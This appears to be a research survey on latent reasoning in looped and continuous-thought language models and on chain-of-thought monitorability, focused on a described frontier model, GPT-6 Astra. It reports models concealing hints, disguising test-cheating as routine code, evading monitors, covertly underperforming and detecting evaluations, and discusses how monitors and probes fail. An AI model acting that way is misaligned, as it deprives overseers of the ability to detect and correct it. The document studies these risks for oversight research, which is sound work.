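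Hao and colleagues tested the method with GPT-2 on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model has to find a path through statements that link invented categories such as "grimpus" and "rorpus":

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full written trace | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Continuous thoughts, in stages | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Blank "pause" tokens instead of thoughts, in stages | 24.1% | 96.6% |
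| Nothing in place of the removed steps, in stages | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Continuous thoughts, without stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |

The ProsQA result appears to strongly favor vectors over words. Hao and colleagues offer the appealing explanation that a vector can keep several paths open at once, while a written step commits the model to one. They infer this from making the model write its next step after one or two continuous thoughts. After one, it spread its probability over several possible steps and gave the top one only 33%. After two, it gave 87% to a step on a different branch.

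But on ProsQA, blank tokens did almost as well, and so did removing the steps without replacing them. Most of the gain there must therefore come from the staged training. Feeding vectors back clearly helped only on GSM8K, where it beat blank tokens by about 10 points, but the written trace still did best.

Coconut also has two practical problems. It needs written traces to learn from, because without the stages it did no better than training on answers alone. It is also slow to train. A developer can process a whole written trace in parallel because every token is known in advance, but *n* continuous thoughts require *n* + 1 passes, run one after another.

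A later method, CODI, trains a model to match the activations of a second model that writes out its reasoning. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies both methods in models of up to 4 billion weights, far smaller than frontier models.

### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe a model called Huginn that has only eight layers. Two of them form an opening block *P*, four form a core *R*, and two form a closing block *C*. The model runs the core *r* times:

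*e* = *P*(input text)

*s*₀ = random noise

*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁), for *i* = 1 to *r*

probabilities for the next token = *C*(*s*ᵣ)

In each loop, the core receives the processed text *e* and the state *s* from the previous loop. With *r* loops, a token passes through 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers, or 132 when *r* is 32.

Unlike Coconut, this design doesn't need written reasoning traces for training. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, which has 3.5 billion weights, on about 800 billion tokens, weighted heavily toward code and mathematical reasoning. They picked the number of loops at random during training, with an average of about 32, so that the model would work with few loops or many. To save memory, they adjusted the core using only the last eight loops. Two earlier attempts failed. In one, the vectors for all the tokens became nearly identical, and in the other, the model learned to ignore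 the looped state and predicted no better with 32 loops than with one.

The successful model's score on GSM8K rose from 0% with one loop to 42% with 32, under lenient marking and with examples that encouraged it to write out its steps. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, the model was close to its best after eight loops. The GSM8K result combines looping with written reasoning, so it doesn't show that loops can replace a trace.

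Geiping and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical model that ran the core only once. After 180 billion training tokens, it scored 2% on GSM8K, while the looped model scored 10%. But the looped model did far more computation per token. They estimate that training the looped model took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights.

### More loops or more weights

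That comparison matters to developers, who could spend the same computation on a larger network. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Loop the Loopies!* that multiplying the number of weights by *N* usually works better than looping *N* times. Their model, Loopie, has 20 billion weights, uses 2 billion of them per token, and loops only twice. They report that it substantially outperforms an ordinary model with 30 billion weights trained with the same amount of computation.

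Loopie and the ordinary model take the same time to train, but Loopie's layers do about 1.42 times as much arithmetic. Loopie keeps up because it stores fewer layers, which frees enough memory to process larger batches and use the chips more efficiently. This is an advantage for a developer, but part of it comes from better use of hardware, which is little evidence that looping is a better way to reason.

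*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared a looped model with an ordinary model about twice its size, both trained with the same amount of computation. With four or five loops, the looped model matched the ordinary one on two reasoning tests but scored lower overall. Going from one loop to five raised the looped model's overall score from 36.6 to 46.9.

Looping also makes a model slower and increases its memory use. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop adds another pass through the block before the user gets a token. A model also stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that later tokens can use them, and it normally needs a separate set for each loop. However, *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) counts it as an advantage that, unlike written steps and continuous thoughts, loops don't lengthen the text. Looped models can also be unstable during training.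 *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) reports loss spikes, sudden jumps in the training error, that some small looped models never recovered from.

Loop counts have tended to fall as these models have grown. Huginn averaged 32 in training, the Ouro models from ByteDance use four, and Loopie uses two. Extra loops may also do less than one would expect. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examined the output of eight looped models after every loop. In six of them, the top choice for 76% to 89% of answer tokens was already final after the first loop. The models didn't change their top choice more often on harder mathematics problems. Huginn was the exception, with only 33% of tokens settled after one loop and 90% after 8 to 11 of the 16 loops in the test.

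Later loops may still be useful when the model picks its word early. Most words in a trace are easy to predict, and the few difficult ones may matter most. Later tokens can also use what the extra loops computed, even if those loops didn't change the current word. Still, these results are little evidence that today's looped models reason at length before each word.

### How much can pass, and how far

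A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, about 3,700 times as much.

The larger figure measures how much information a vector could hold, not how much a model stores in it. It counts every possible pattern of bits, including patterns the model never produces and differences too small for its later layers to detect. Many of the vector's numbers also vary together, so they carry overlapping information. Training rewards a model for storing what helps with later predictions, which may be very little. On GSM8K, Coconut with six continuous thoughts did worse than a model that wrote about 25 tokens.

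The token figure is also an upper limit, since most words are fairly predictable. Recent OpenAI models have a log-perplexity below 0.8 on code, which means less than 0.8 / ln 2, or about 1.2 bits, per token. Nobody knows the real ratio between the two channels, but a vector has room for several unfinished ideas at once, and a reader has no dictionary for it.

The two designs affect this channel differently. Coconut widens it, because a whole vector passes from one position to the next. A looped model still has to squeeze its result into a token at the end, but it can do much more work before then:

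layers between written tokens = fixed layers + *r* × looped layers

We can estimate Huginn's serial depth with Sheffield and colleagues' approximation. For vectors of 5,280 numbers and a text of 4,096 tokens, each layer adds about 52 + 12 + 17 = 81 sequential operations.

| Loops | Layers | Approximate serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 650 |
| 32 | 132 | 10,700 |
| 64 | 260 | 21,100 |

Huginn isn't a reasoning model, but at 64 loops its few layers would make it deeper than any open-source reasoning model that Sheffield and colleagues measured. A developer can also raise *r* after training, when it is too late to add ordinary layers. In Coconut, the depth is multiplied by the number of continuous thoughts. A 60-layer model with 100 continuous thoughts passes through 101 × 60 = 6,060 layers before it writes anything.

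The limit for looped models also depends on how they store earlier results. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues tried giving each token only four storage slots, which later loops overwrite. With 32 loops, the slot that first holds the results of loop 1 ends up holding those of loop 29. The next token reads that slot in its first loop, so the output of a late loop enters an early loop without going through a written word. The chain can then grow from token to token, so the table above no longer gives its maximum length.

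This setting didn't lower Huginn's score on a conversation test. In another test, each token's loops started from the previous token's final state instead of from noise, which saved one or two loops and in effect combined the two designs. Huginn wasn't trained with either setting, so it may not carry much reasoning across tokens this way. But a developer who wants to keep a looped model's reasoning in the text has to control what the loops can read as well as how many loops run.

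### Do more loops make a trace less monitorable?

Speculation that GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design has made it a practical question whether a looped model's chain of thought can be monitored. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested this on two Ouro reasoning models, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion weights. ByteDance trained both to loop four times, and the study ran the same weights with four, six and eight loops.

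They used eight tasks. In five of them, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess, and in the other three it included a condition that should affect the answer. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, read the trace and judged whether it showed that the model had relied on this information. The score corrects for questions the model could have solved anyway:

score = share of right answers whose trace reveals the influence / share of right answers due to the added information

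The score can't exceed 100%. If a model is right in one of four attempts without the guess and in all four with it, the guess accounts for at least three-quarters of the right answers. If two of the four traces reveal the guess's influence, the score is 0.5 / 0.75, or 67%. Unlike Guan and colleagues' measure, this score doesn't penalize false alarms.

In one version of the test, the prompt told the model not to reveal the guess. The scores for the five guess tasks were:

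| Task | 1.4B, 4 loops | 1.4B, 8 loops | 2.6B, 4 loops | 2.6B, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 78% | 42% | 74% | 58% |
| Science | 41% | 24% | 52% | 44% |
| Engineering | 54% | 44% | 47% | 43% |
| Health | 39% | 59% | 39% | 33% |
| Safety | 10% | 9% | 20% | 20% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 63% | 58% | 64% | 60% |

The drop on logic questions is large, but the smaller model's traces became more revealing on health questions. When nobody asked the models to hide anything, the averages hardly changed, falling from 71% to 69% for the smaller model and staying at 72% for the larger one. In one logic puzzle, the model referred to the user's guess 22 times with four loops, used it as a check with six, and gave the same answer without mentioning the guess with eight.

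This comes fairly close to a comparison at equal capability. In the test with concealment, the smaller model's average pass rate was 67% at both depths, and the larger one's went from 76% to 77%. The traces didn't get shorter overall either. So on some tasks, extra loops lowered monitorability without making the model better.

This doesn't show that the models had moved useful reasoning out of the text. They were running at twice the depth ByteDance trained them for, and Olszowiec and colleagues found that these same Ouro reasoning models got worse at predicting the text of a prompt as the loops went on. The extra depth may have made the models behave oddly in ways that affected what they mentioned. They may also have become better at obeying the order to conceal the guess, which would be closer to a rise in CoT controllability. Like most hint tests, this one also provides little evidence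 about tasks where a model needs its trace.

Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models. Without concealment, it averaged 81% and the others 66% to 77%. With concealment, it scored 79%, about the same as the best of them. They matched the models on size, number of layers or effective depth, but not on capability, and the training data also differed. The comparison is reassuring about a model that loops twice, but it doesn't show what would happen at 32 loops, or whether looping is worse for monitoring than another route to the same ability.

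### Reading the vectors

If the reasoning moves into activations, people may be able to read it there. Looped models offer a convenient place to start. Every loop ends at the same point in the network, so the output layers can turn the state after any loop into a prediction of the next token.

Lu and colleagues tried this on Huginn in 2025. According to *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, a summary of their study, they gave the model arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer immediately, and decoded its state through 16 loops. If Huginn worked step by step, one might expect 17 to appear before 34. Olszowiec and colleagues report that the decoded words instead fluctuated, varied with the layer being read, and showed no clear hidden chain of thought.

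This could mean that Huginn doesn't reason in steps on such problems, or that it does so in a form these tools miss. By contrast, when Hao and colleagues decoded Coconut's first continuous thought on a word problem, it often corresponded to possible intermediate values in the calculation. But they had trained Coconut on written steps, and they knew which numbers to expect.

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, a newer method from Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026. The lens measures how each activation affects what the model eventually writes, beyond just the next token, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens can therefore pick out a concept that a model is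 ready to put into words but hasn't written.

Anthropic found that the model uses these concepts to reason. For example, once "France" becomes active in this way, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked this part of the activations, Claude still held normal conversations but lost its more complex abilities. This is promising for monitoring, because the reasoning that matters most for safety may use these concepts.

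The lens's output is still much less useful than a trace. A reader can't tell from a list containing "France" and "currency" whether the model is answering a question or planning a theft, or how one concept led to the next. Anthropic also says that most of what a model does, including fluent speech and simple recall, doesn't involve these concepts, so a monitor that relied on the lens would miss anything harmful in that activity. The lens also appears less reliable in looped models. Olszowiec and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which it stopped working at the boundaries between loops in Ouro and worked for only about two loops in Huginn.

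Probes like Goodfire's are simpler. Developers train a probe on activations from examples with and without some property, such as cheating. It takes little enough compute to run on every token, and it doesn't require the model to write anything. Olszowiec and colleagues describe earlier work in which changes in a probe's readings over a trace predicted what an ordinary reasoning model would do later.

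But probe results are easy to misread. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a tiny looped model on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward, then trained probes on the model's state after every loop. At every depth, the probes perfectly separated inputs that contained the leak from those that didn't. So did a probe on the same model before this training, and a probe that saw only the input. All the probes had detected the leak in the input, so their perfect scores were no evidence about what the model did with it.

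Controls like these should be routine. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* takes a similar approach for ordinary traces, comparing several kinds of probe with language models that read the text and with a simple classifier based on word counts. A probe that can't outperform the word-count classifier gives a developer little information about hidden reasoning.

Even a good probe detects only what its makers trained it to detect. METR could learn from the traces that the agents attacking Hugging Face were mostly trying to understand the scoring program. A probe for the theft of answer keys might have detected nothing, and nobody would have built one in advance to detect curiosity about the scoring program.

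## Why recent frontier models are harder to read

Tools for reading activations are still immature, so developers rely mainly on the written trace to see how a model reasons. This became harder in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its new flagship, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Several things changed at once between GPT-6 Astra and its July predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and researchers disagree about which change matters most.

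### Shorter traces with less in them

OpenAI gave both models the tests that Guan and colleagues designed in 2025. In each test, a model does a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and OpenAI checks the monitor's answer. The question might be whether a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, or whether the model cheated on a programming task. OpenAI did not encourage the models to evade the monitor in these tests.

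The monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol itself, received either the trace alone, the actions and final output alone, or everything. Astra got a lower monitorability score than Sol at most trace lengths when the monitor received the trace alone or everything. It scored higher than Sol only when the monitor received just the actions and final output.

Most of the fall occurs because Astra writes shorter traces than Sol and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. Suppose a monitor catches 40% of misbehavior when the trace is short and 80% when it is long. If Sol writes short traces in 20% of its attempts, the monitor catches 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80% = 72% of its misbehavior. If Astra writes them in 60%, the monitor catches only 56%, even though its traces reveal as much as Sol's traces of the same length.

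When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, most of the gap disappeared. It remained on two tests, one with health questions that included the patient's own opinion and one with tasks where the model could take destructive actions. In both, information that OpenAI had added to the prompt changed Astra's answers, but the reasons in the trace appeared unrelated to that information. Bürger and colleagues had found the same kind of omission when the information was the patient's sex.

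The wording also became less direct. On a programming test that tempts models to get around a constraint, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the workaround as ordinary code organization. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* reported that Astra is more likely to conceal its reasoning intentionally, a stronger claim than these particular results support.

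Only part of Astra's better score from actions alone is a real improvement. On two tests, its final answers mentioned the added information more often than Sol's did. On another, Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding what it had done.

### Control over the trace

Astra is also much better at following instructions about how to reason. In its March 2026 study, OpenAI had found that no frontier model it tested could do so more than 15.4% of the time. Long traces are harder to control than short ones, so for Astra OpenAI compared traces of similar length. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own version of the test and also measured what the models could do without a trace:

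| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed the instruction (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Traces that followed the instruction (AISI) | not given | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon in mathematics without a trace (AISI) | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

In one example, OpenAI asked models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about anything except the question. GPT-5.5 and Sol discussed the odd instruction in their traces, then named the official there anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. It could do this only because it didn't need the trace to recall the answer, so the example shows its ability to answer without written reasoning as much as its control over what it writes in the trace.

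Astra's time horizon is more than eight times Sol's, but AISI warns that contamination may have inflated it. If some of the test problems, or similar ones, were in Astra's training data, the model may have remembered the answers. Remembering an answer takes no visible reasoning, so this test can't distinguish it from silent calculation.

AISI also found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5. A reader can generally follow the raw text, but more of its phrases have no clear meaning. Some of these would probably make sense to someone who knew the context. AISI has preliminary evidence that the traces become harder to read late in a long task.

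Adversarial tests, in which OpenAI gave the models a reason to evade monitoring, also went worse for Astra than for Sol.

### What monitors still caught

Monitors that could see the model's actions as well as its trace still worked in most of the sabotage tests, and in those tests a sensitive monitor with access to everything caught nearly all the attempts. Sabotage such as deleting data or disabling a safeguard requires an action, and that action alone is often enough to reveal it.

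Deliberate underperformance is different because a model that does a bad job on a piece of safety research acts much the same whether or not it was trying. A reasoning trace could show which was the case. OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly.

Another experiment tested whether Astra could hide reasoning that it had to write down. OpenAI asked the model to secretly solve a hard mathematics problem while it worked on a programming task. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so it could hardly solve them in its activations alone. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with access to everything always detected it. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't yet conceal necessary reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning.

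This is the best evidence in the system card for the argument from necessity that Korbak and colleagues made in 2025. But the case is a favorable one, because mathematics is easy to recognize in the middle of a programming task and the monitor was set up to look for it. A harmful project may also need a lot of writing that isn't suspicious, such as notes on how a system works. If the model can do the incriminating part without writing it down, the trace can be necessary for the project without revealing its purpose.

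GPT-6.2 Astra, the next model, evades trace monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests and shows more signs of detecting when it is being evaluated, according to its system card as quoted by thezvi.

### How much Astra can do in one pass

Since the AISI figure may be inflated, an independent estimate is valuable. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* comes from the researchers behind Think Fast, a study published before Astra that measured silent ability on a wide range of tasks. They told Astra to give its answer as the very first token, and confirmed that it produced no reasoning tokens. These are some of the results:

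| Test, without a trace | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chained look-ups, each using the result of the one before | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 tests, and its average lead across all 37 was 19.5 percentage points. The comparison may slightly overstate Astra's advantage, because the researchers gave it a new prompt that helped it answer immediately. Still, contamination of one set of mathematics problems would not easily explain a gain across so many kinds of task.

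Turning these scores into a time horizon is harder because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the tests, and a curve fitted to tests a model has nearly mastered gives little information about where it would begin to fail. The plain fit gives a horizon of 150 minutes, with an upper limit far beyond anything the tests could measure. To pull the curve down at the far end, the researchers added ten imaginary tests with problems that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would get them all wrong. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes.

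One reader objected that the added zeros contradict the curve the researchers were fitting. The researchers replied that the curve is uninformative when a model has mastered most of the tests, and that it would be surprising if Astra could solve day-long problems in one pass when it still fails at short Sudokus. Their reply is reasonable, but the result depends on how many imaginary tests they add. With three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the central estimate is 43 minutes. Leaving out the mastered tests gives 9 minutes. The researchers settle on a range of 8 minutes to an hour, and think 15 to 40 minutes most likely. The comparable figure for GPT-5.5 is 3 minutes, but its range is from less than one minute to 62 minutes.

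Measuring the horizon at 50% accuracy also makes silent reasoning sound more dependable than it is. With the same ten imaginary tests, Astra's horizon at 80% accuracy is only about a minute and a half.

The researchers also tried adding filler to the prompt. The numbers from 1 to 500 raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 points. Pfau and colleagues cite tests from 2023 in which filler did not help commercial models, but they thought a benefit might emerge at larger scale. Astra apparently does benefit on at least some problems, so extra tokens can improve its answers even when their content is irrelevant.

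### Is greater intelligence enough to explain it?

OpenAI's statements point mainly to greater capability as the reason. At the launch, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that as models become more capable, it gets harder to understand exactly what they can do, according to CNA. The system card adds that controllability has risen along with the ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning. A model that can solve a problem in its activations needs to write less, and it can use what it does write to follow an instruction.

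This explanation accounts for the shorter traces and fits the recovery of monitorability when traces are long. It explains the size of the jump less well. Using data up to April 2026, Think Fast forecast that silent horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the paper's estimate for Astra is right, the model reached that level about three years early.

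The forecast may have missed because intelligence itself jumped, so the miss doesn't prove that something else was at work. GPT-6 Astra improved greatly on many benchmarks, including ones that let models write as much as they like. But "greater intelligence" explains little, since it only restates that the model got better at many things together. It doesn't identify what change in training made Astra so much better at reasoning silently.

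Controllability is a more serious problem. OpenAI's March study found that reinforcement learning lowered controllability, but OpenAI found that in Astra, unlike in previous models, it rose during reinforcement learning. Something about the starting model or the training tasks must have changed the effect.

OpenAI says it is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the trace was responsible, which leaves indirect pressure as a possible cause. If training increasingly rewards a model for obeying detailed instructions about its final answer, such as its length, format or tone, the model might learn to apply such instructions to its trace as well, an effect Redwood Research calls spillover. Newer models' training text also contains far more about how developers monitor traces, which could have contributed. Neither explanation has direct evidence, and OpenAI says it is still investigating.

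### The dispute over recurrent depth

The most heated argument has been about Astra's architecture. Shortly before the model's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had built it partly with a technique that raises capability but hides reasoning. According to Infobae, one reaction was that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Pachocki called the report "confused" but gave no details and didn't deny that the model used greater depth.

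Recurrent depth, the technique under discussion, runs the same layers several times before each token. It could make a model's reasoning harder to read because it lets the model take more steps in a row without writing anything. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers think Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Pachocki has himself warned against a race toward models that nobody can monitor, and people on both sides of the argument signed the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues.

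Some of the evidence seems at first to support the suspicion. Astra made large gains on tasks that require sequential steps, which are the tasks extra loops should help most. In the chained look-ups, for example, it handled chains of ten without a mistake.

But ten steps in a row don't require unusual depth, since a network with 60 ordinary layers has room for them several times over. The open models that Xin tested with the boxes failed at four swaps even though they had enough layers for more, which shows that a model can leave depth unused. Better training may have taught Astra to use ordinary layers more fully.

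Pachocki has said that the serial depth of OpenAI's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that includes both shallower and deeper models, Sol could have half of GPT-4's depth and Astra twice GPT-4's depth, so depth could have increased at most fourfold from Sol to Astra. We can't tell how much of an eightfold rise in the time horizon such a big change would explain, because the time people need for a problem doesn't measure how many steps a network must do in sequence.

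OpenAI also says it is quite confident that architectural changes didn't cause the rise in controllability. Read literally, this doesn't rule out that they contributed to the rise in silent ability, which is the effect one would expect from recurrent depth. Sebastian Raschka, who has written about both looped models and OpenAI's pretraining chart, warns that there is no public confirmation that looping made Astra harder to monitor. Sify reports that he considers the connection much weaker than some headlines suggested.

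Outsiders can't resolve this, but OpenAI probably could. If Astra does loop, and its design allows the change, the company could run it with fewer loops and measure how much worse it gets at solving problems without a written trace. A cleaner test would train two smaller models on the same data with the same amount of computation, one with loops and one without, and compare their scores with and without a trace.

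### Why better pretraining should help a model reason silently

Pretraining is the other obvious possible cause. On OpenAI's internal chart, log-perplexity hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply through the GPT-6 models. Models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning jumped in the same months. There is good reason to expect the two to improve together, because log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text without writing out any reasoning.

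A code file might contain a line that checks whether 23 − 20 + 6 equals some number. To predict that number well, the model has to do the sum in its activations. The error on the right token is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 if the model gives it a probability of 10%, but only about 0.11 if the model can do the sum and gives it 90%.

Few tokens are like this. Most of them complete a familiar word or a standard phrase. Suppose that 2% of tokens require some calculation, and a better model improves on each of them by the amount above. The average error then falls by

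0.02 × (2.30 − 0.11) ≈ 0.044

GPT-4 and the model that began solving open mathematics problems differ by about 0.15 in log-perplexity on OpenAI's chart. In this example, a large gain in silent calculation would account for less than a third of that improvement, so small changes in log-perplexity can hide large changes in what a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

A model can also lower its log-perplexity by learning the names of more software functions, or the habits of a particular group of programmers, without getting better at reasoning. OpenAI measured log-perplexity on its own code, where such knowledge helps a lot. So a lower log-perplexity probably means a model can reason better silently, but it doesn't tell us how much better.

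The timing fits the pretraining explanation only loosely. On the chart, log-perplexity began to fall with GPT-5.3, but the later GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still had silent horizons of only three or four minutes on the two sets of tests. If log-perplexity alone explained the silent horizon, we might have expected a steadier climb. GPT-4.5 would be a useful check because it had an unusually low log-perplexity for its time and came before the recent changes in architecture and training. If it also did unusually well without a reasoning trace, that would considerably strengthen the case for pretraining.

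Before Astra, Epoch AI had noticed that models were getting better at reasoning in a single pass and that reinforcement learning didn't seem to be the cause. The breadth of Astra's improvement suggests the same. It gained 25 points on science questions, which require a lot of knowledge, as well as on puzzles that mainly require steps in sequence. Extra depth alone is unlikely to explain the gain on science questions.

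### OpenAI's study of its own models

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how its training had changed from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to the business publication Inc. Russia, the researchers found that newer models can increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out the steps in detail. They linked this loss of transparency to greater capability, architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation.

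This list of causes is longer than September's and now includes architecture. The two statements can both be true, because in September OpenAI denied that architecture was behind the rise in controllability, while the November finding concerns transparency more generally, which also depends on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out. The system card therefore doesn't prove that architecture had no effect at all.

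Efforts to save computation deserve more attention as a possible cause than they have had. Astra uses fewer reasoning tokens than Sol in many of OpenAI's tests, which a developer has good commercial reasons to want. Arora and Zanette's experiments showed how rewarding brevity removes checking and second thoughts from a trace. If OpenAI applied similar pressure to Astra, some of the lost monitorability would result from a choice the company could reverse.

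Inc. Russia identifies which factors matter but not how much each one does, so its account doesn't settle whether pretraining or architecture did more. Even precise figures would need careful interpretation, because developers change the data, the network and the reinforcement learning together when they build a new model, and comparing released models can't easily separate the effects. Separating them requires changing one factor while holding the others fixed. That experiment is expensive at frontier scale, and a smaller version may give different results.

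We can be fairly confident that Astra is harder to read because it writes less, can do more without writing, and gained more control over its reasoning trace during reinforcement learning. Better pretraining is the most plausible main source of its ability to do more without writing. Architecture may also contribute, but we don't know how much. Nobody has publicly explained why reinforcement learning increased Astra's control over its trace when it had reduced that control in other models.

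### Two imperfect measures

Much of this dispute concerns silent ability and controllability, because researchers can measure both with ordinary test questions. Neither is the same as monitorability.

Models may use their ability to solve problems without written reasoning less often than they could, because a model may still write out its reasoning on a problem it could solve immediately. OpenAI also doesn't plan to offer the version of Astra that AISI tested without reasoning. And the sabotage tests showed that a monitor can sometimes catch an action even when the model planned it without writing anything down.

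The time scale is also easy to misunderstand. One commenter on the independent estimate argued that even four minutes of planning is enough for a person to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions might help, and that a model could repeat such thoughts any number of times during a long task. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes wasn't enough to plan an ambitious project or to evade good monitors, if companies were moderately competent, but found the trend extremely concerning.

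The point about repetition is weaker than it sounds, because an ordinary transformer can carry a finished result from one pass to the next only through a written token. A hundred silent half-hours are therefore more like a hundred separate attempts by someone who can keep only a few words of notes between them than like 50 hours of continuous planning. Later passes can, however, also use some of the earlier activations. The first point is harder to dismiss, because a harmful decision may require only brief thought.

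High controllability doesn't mean that a model is inclined to hide anything, or that it would succeed. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's November study found that in some tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors. The researchers therefore treat controllability as an indirect sign of risk, not proof of deception.

Control also works better in some directions than in others. When OpenAI asked Astra to make its reasoning less monitorable on a programming test, the monitor caught less of its cheating, but asking for more monitorable reasoning didn't improve detection. A general ability to shape the trace should have helped with both requests, so the controllability score must miss something about how the model writes when it cheats.

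AISI reported that Astra has abilities that could enable it to evade monitoring, but didn't test whether it succeeds in doing so. AISI also didn't have time to test the model on long tasks with tools, and it made no claim about overall monitorability. Even a low score on both measures wouldn't have guaranteed that the model could be monitored, since the traces in Bürger and colleagues' diagnosis task were necessary but still left out an influence on the answer.

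## What it costs to keep reasoning readable

Developers can still influence how much of a model's reasoning appears in its trace by choosing what to grade in training, how large a network to run, how many steps the network can do between tokens, and whether to reward informative traces. Each choice made for the sake of readability has drawbacks that a rival who ignores readability avoids.

### Leaving the trace ungraded

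Keeping reasoning traces out of the reward removes the model's direct incentive to write reasoning that a grader will score highly. It takes no extra tokens or time, but the developer gives up a useful training signal. In OpenAI's penalty experiment, light grading of the trace made models more capable and better behaved. *CoT Monitoring*, the technical paper on that experiment, calls giving up this signal a "monitorability tax". The developer also has to check that no grader sees the trace by accident.

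Grading only a model's answers can still change its reasoning traces. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 conference paper, identifies two ways this happens. The style of the answers can spill over into the traces. Also, an innocent-looking trace can make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces the trace. The researchers tried a fix for each, and their post, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, reports that the fixes improved monitorability in two of three settings with no loss of task performance. Some protection may therefore be possible with almost no performance loss, at least in small experiments.

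Training on answers alone can also make reasoning traces easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* links these gains to the model settling into narrower, more predictable patterns. But the gains were negligible when the training problems were too hard, and frontier developers keep moving to harder problems.

### A smaller model that thinks longer

A developer can also have a smaller model reason for longer, so that less computation happens between one written token and the next. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model with high reasoning effort can match a larger one with low effort and be easier to monitor, but takes more computation overall.

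In the earlier example, a model with 20 billion weights wrote ten times as many tokens as one with 200 billion and used the same compute. If the smaller model needs 15 times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy, it uses 50% more compute than the larger one. The user also waits longer, because the model writes its tokens one after another. If the small model writes 15,000 tokens at 150 per second and the large one writes 1,000 at 50 per second, the small model takes 100 seconds to answer and the large one takes 20.

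This tradeoff is reasonable for some work, such as letting an agent change a company's security systems. It isn't an option for the hardest problems, where the largest model already reasons for as long as is useful and no smaller model can match it.

### Limiting the hidden steps

The argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning depends on a limit to how many serial steps the model can perform without writing. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends that developers prefer architectures that need written traces for long serial reasoning, until people can learn as much from a model's activations as from its traces.

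Published research suggests that developers currently give up little capability by keeping models' reasoning in language. Gao and colleagues, who built the looped model Loopie, acknowledge that adding weights usually works better than adding loops. Developers may give up more in the future. Davies and Bearman warn that removing the language bottleneck could make models much more efficient and capable, which gives developers a competitive reason to try.

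A limit on depth also doesn't prevent a model from learning to fit reasoning into its existing layers. If OpenAI's account is accurate, GPT-6 Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, so a limit set at twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed it.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) offers a second measure that would catch such cases. Developers would estimate how much a new method raises a model's score on a broad capability index when the model writes no trace, and compare this with the rise in its ordinary score. If the two scores have usually risen by the same amount, a method that adds six points without a trace but only two with a trace would stand out, whatever the network's depth.

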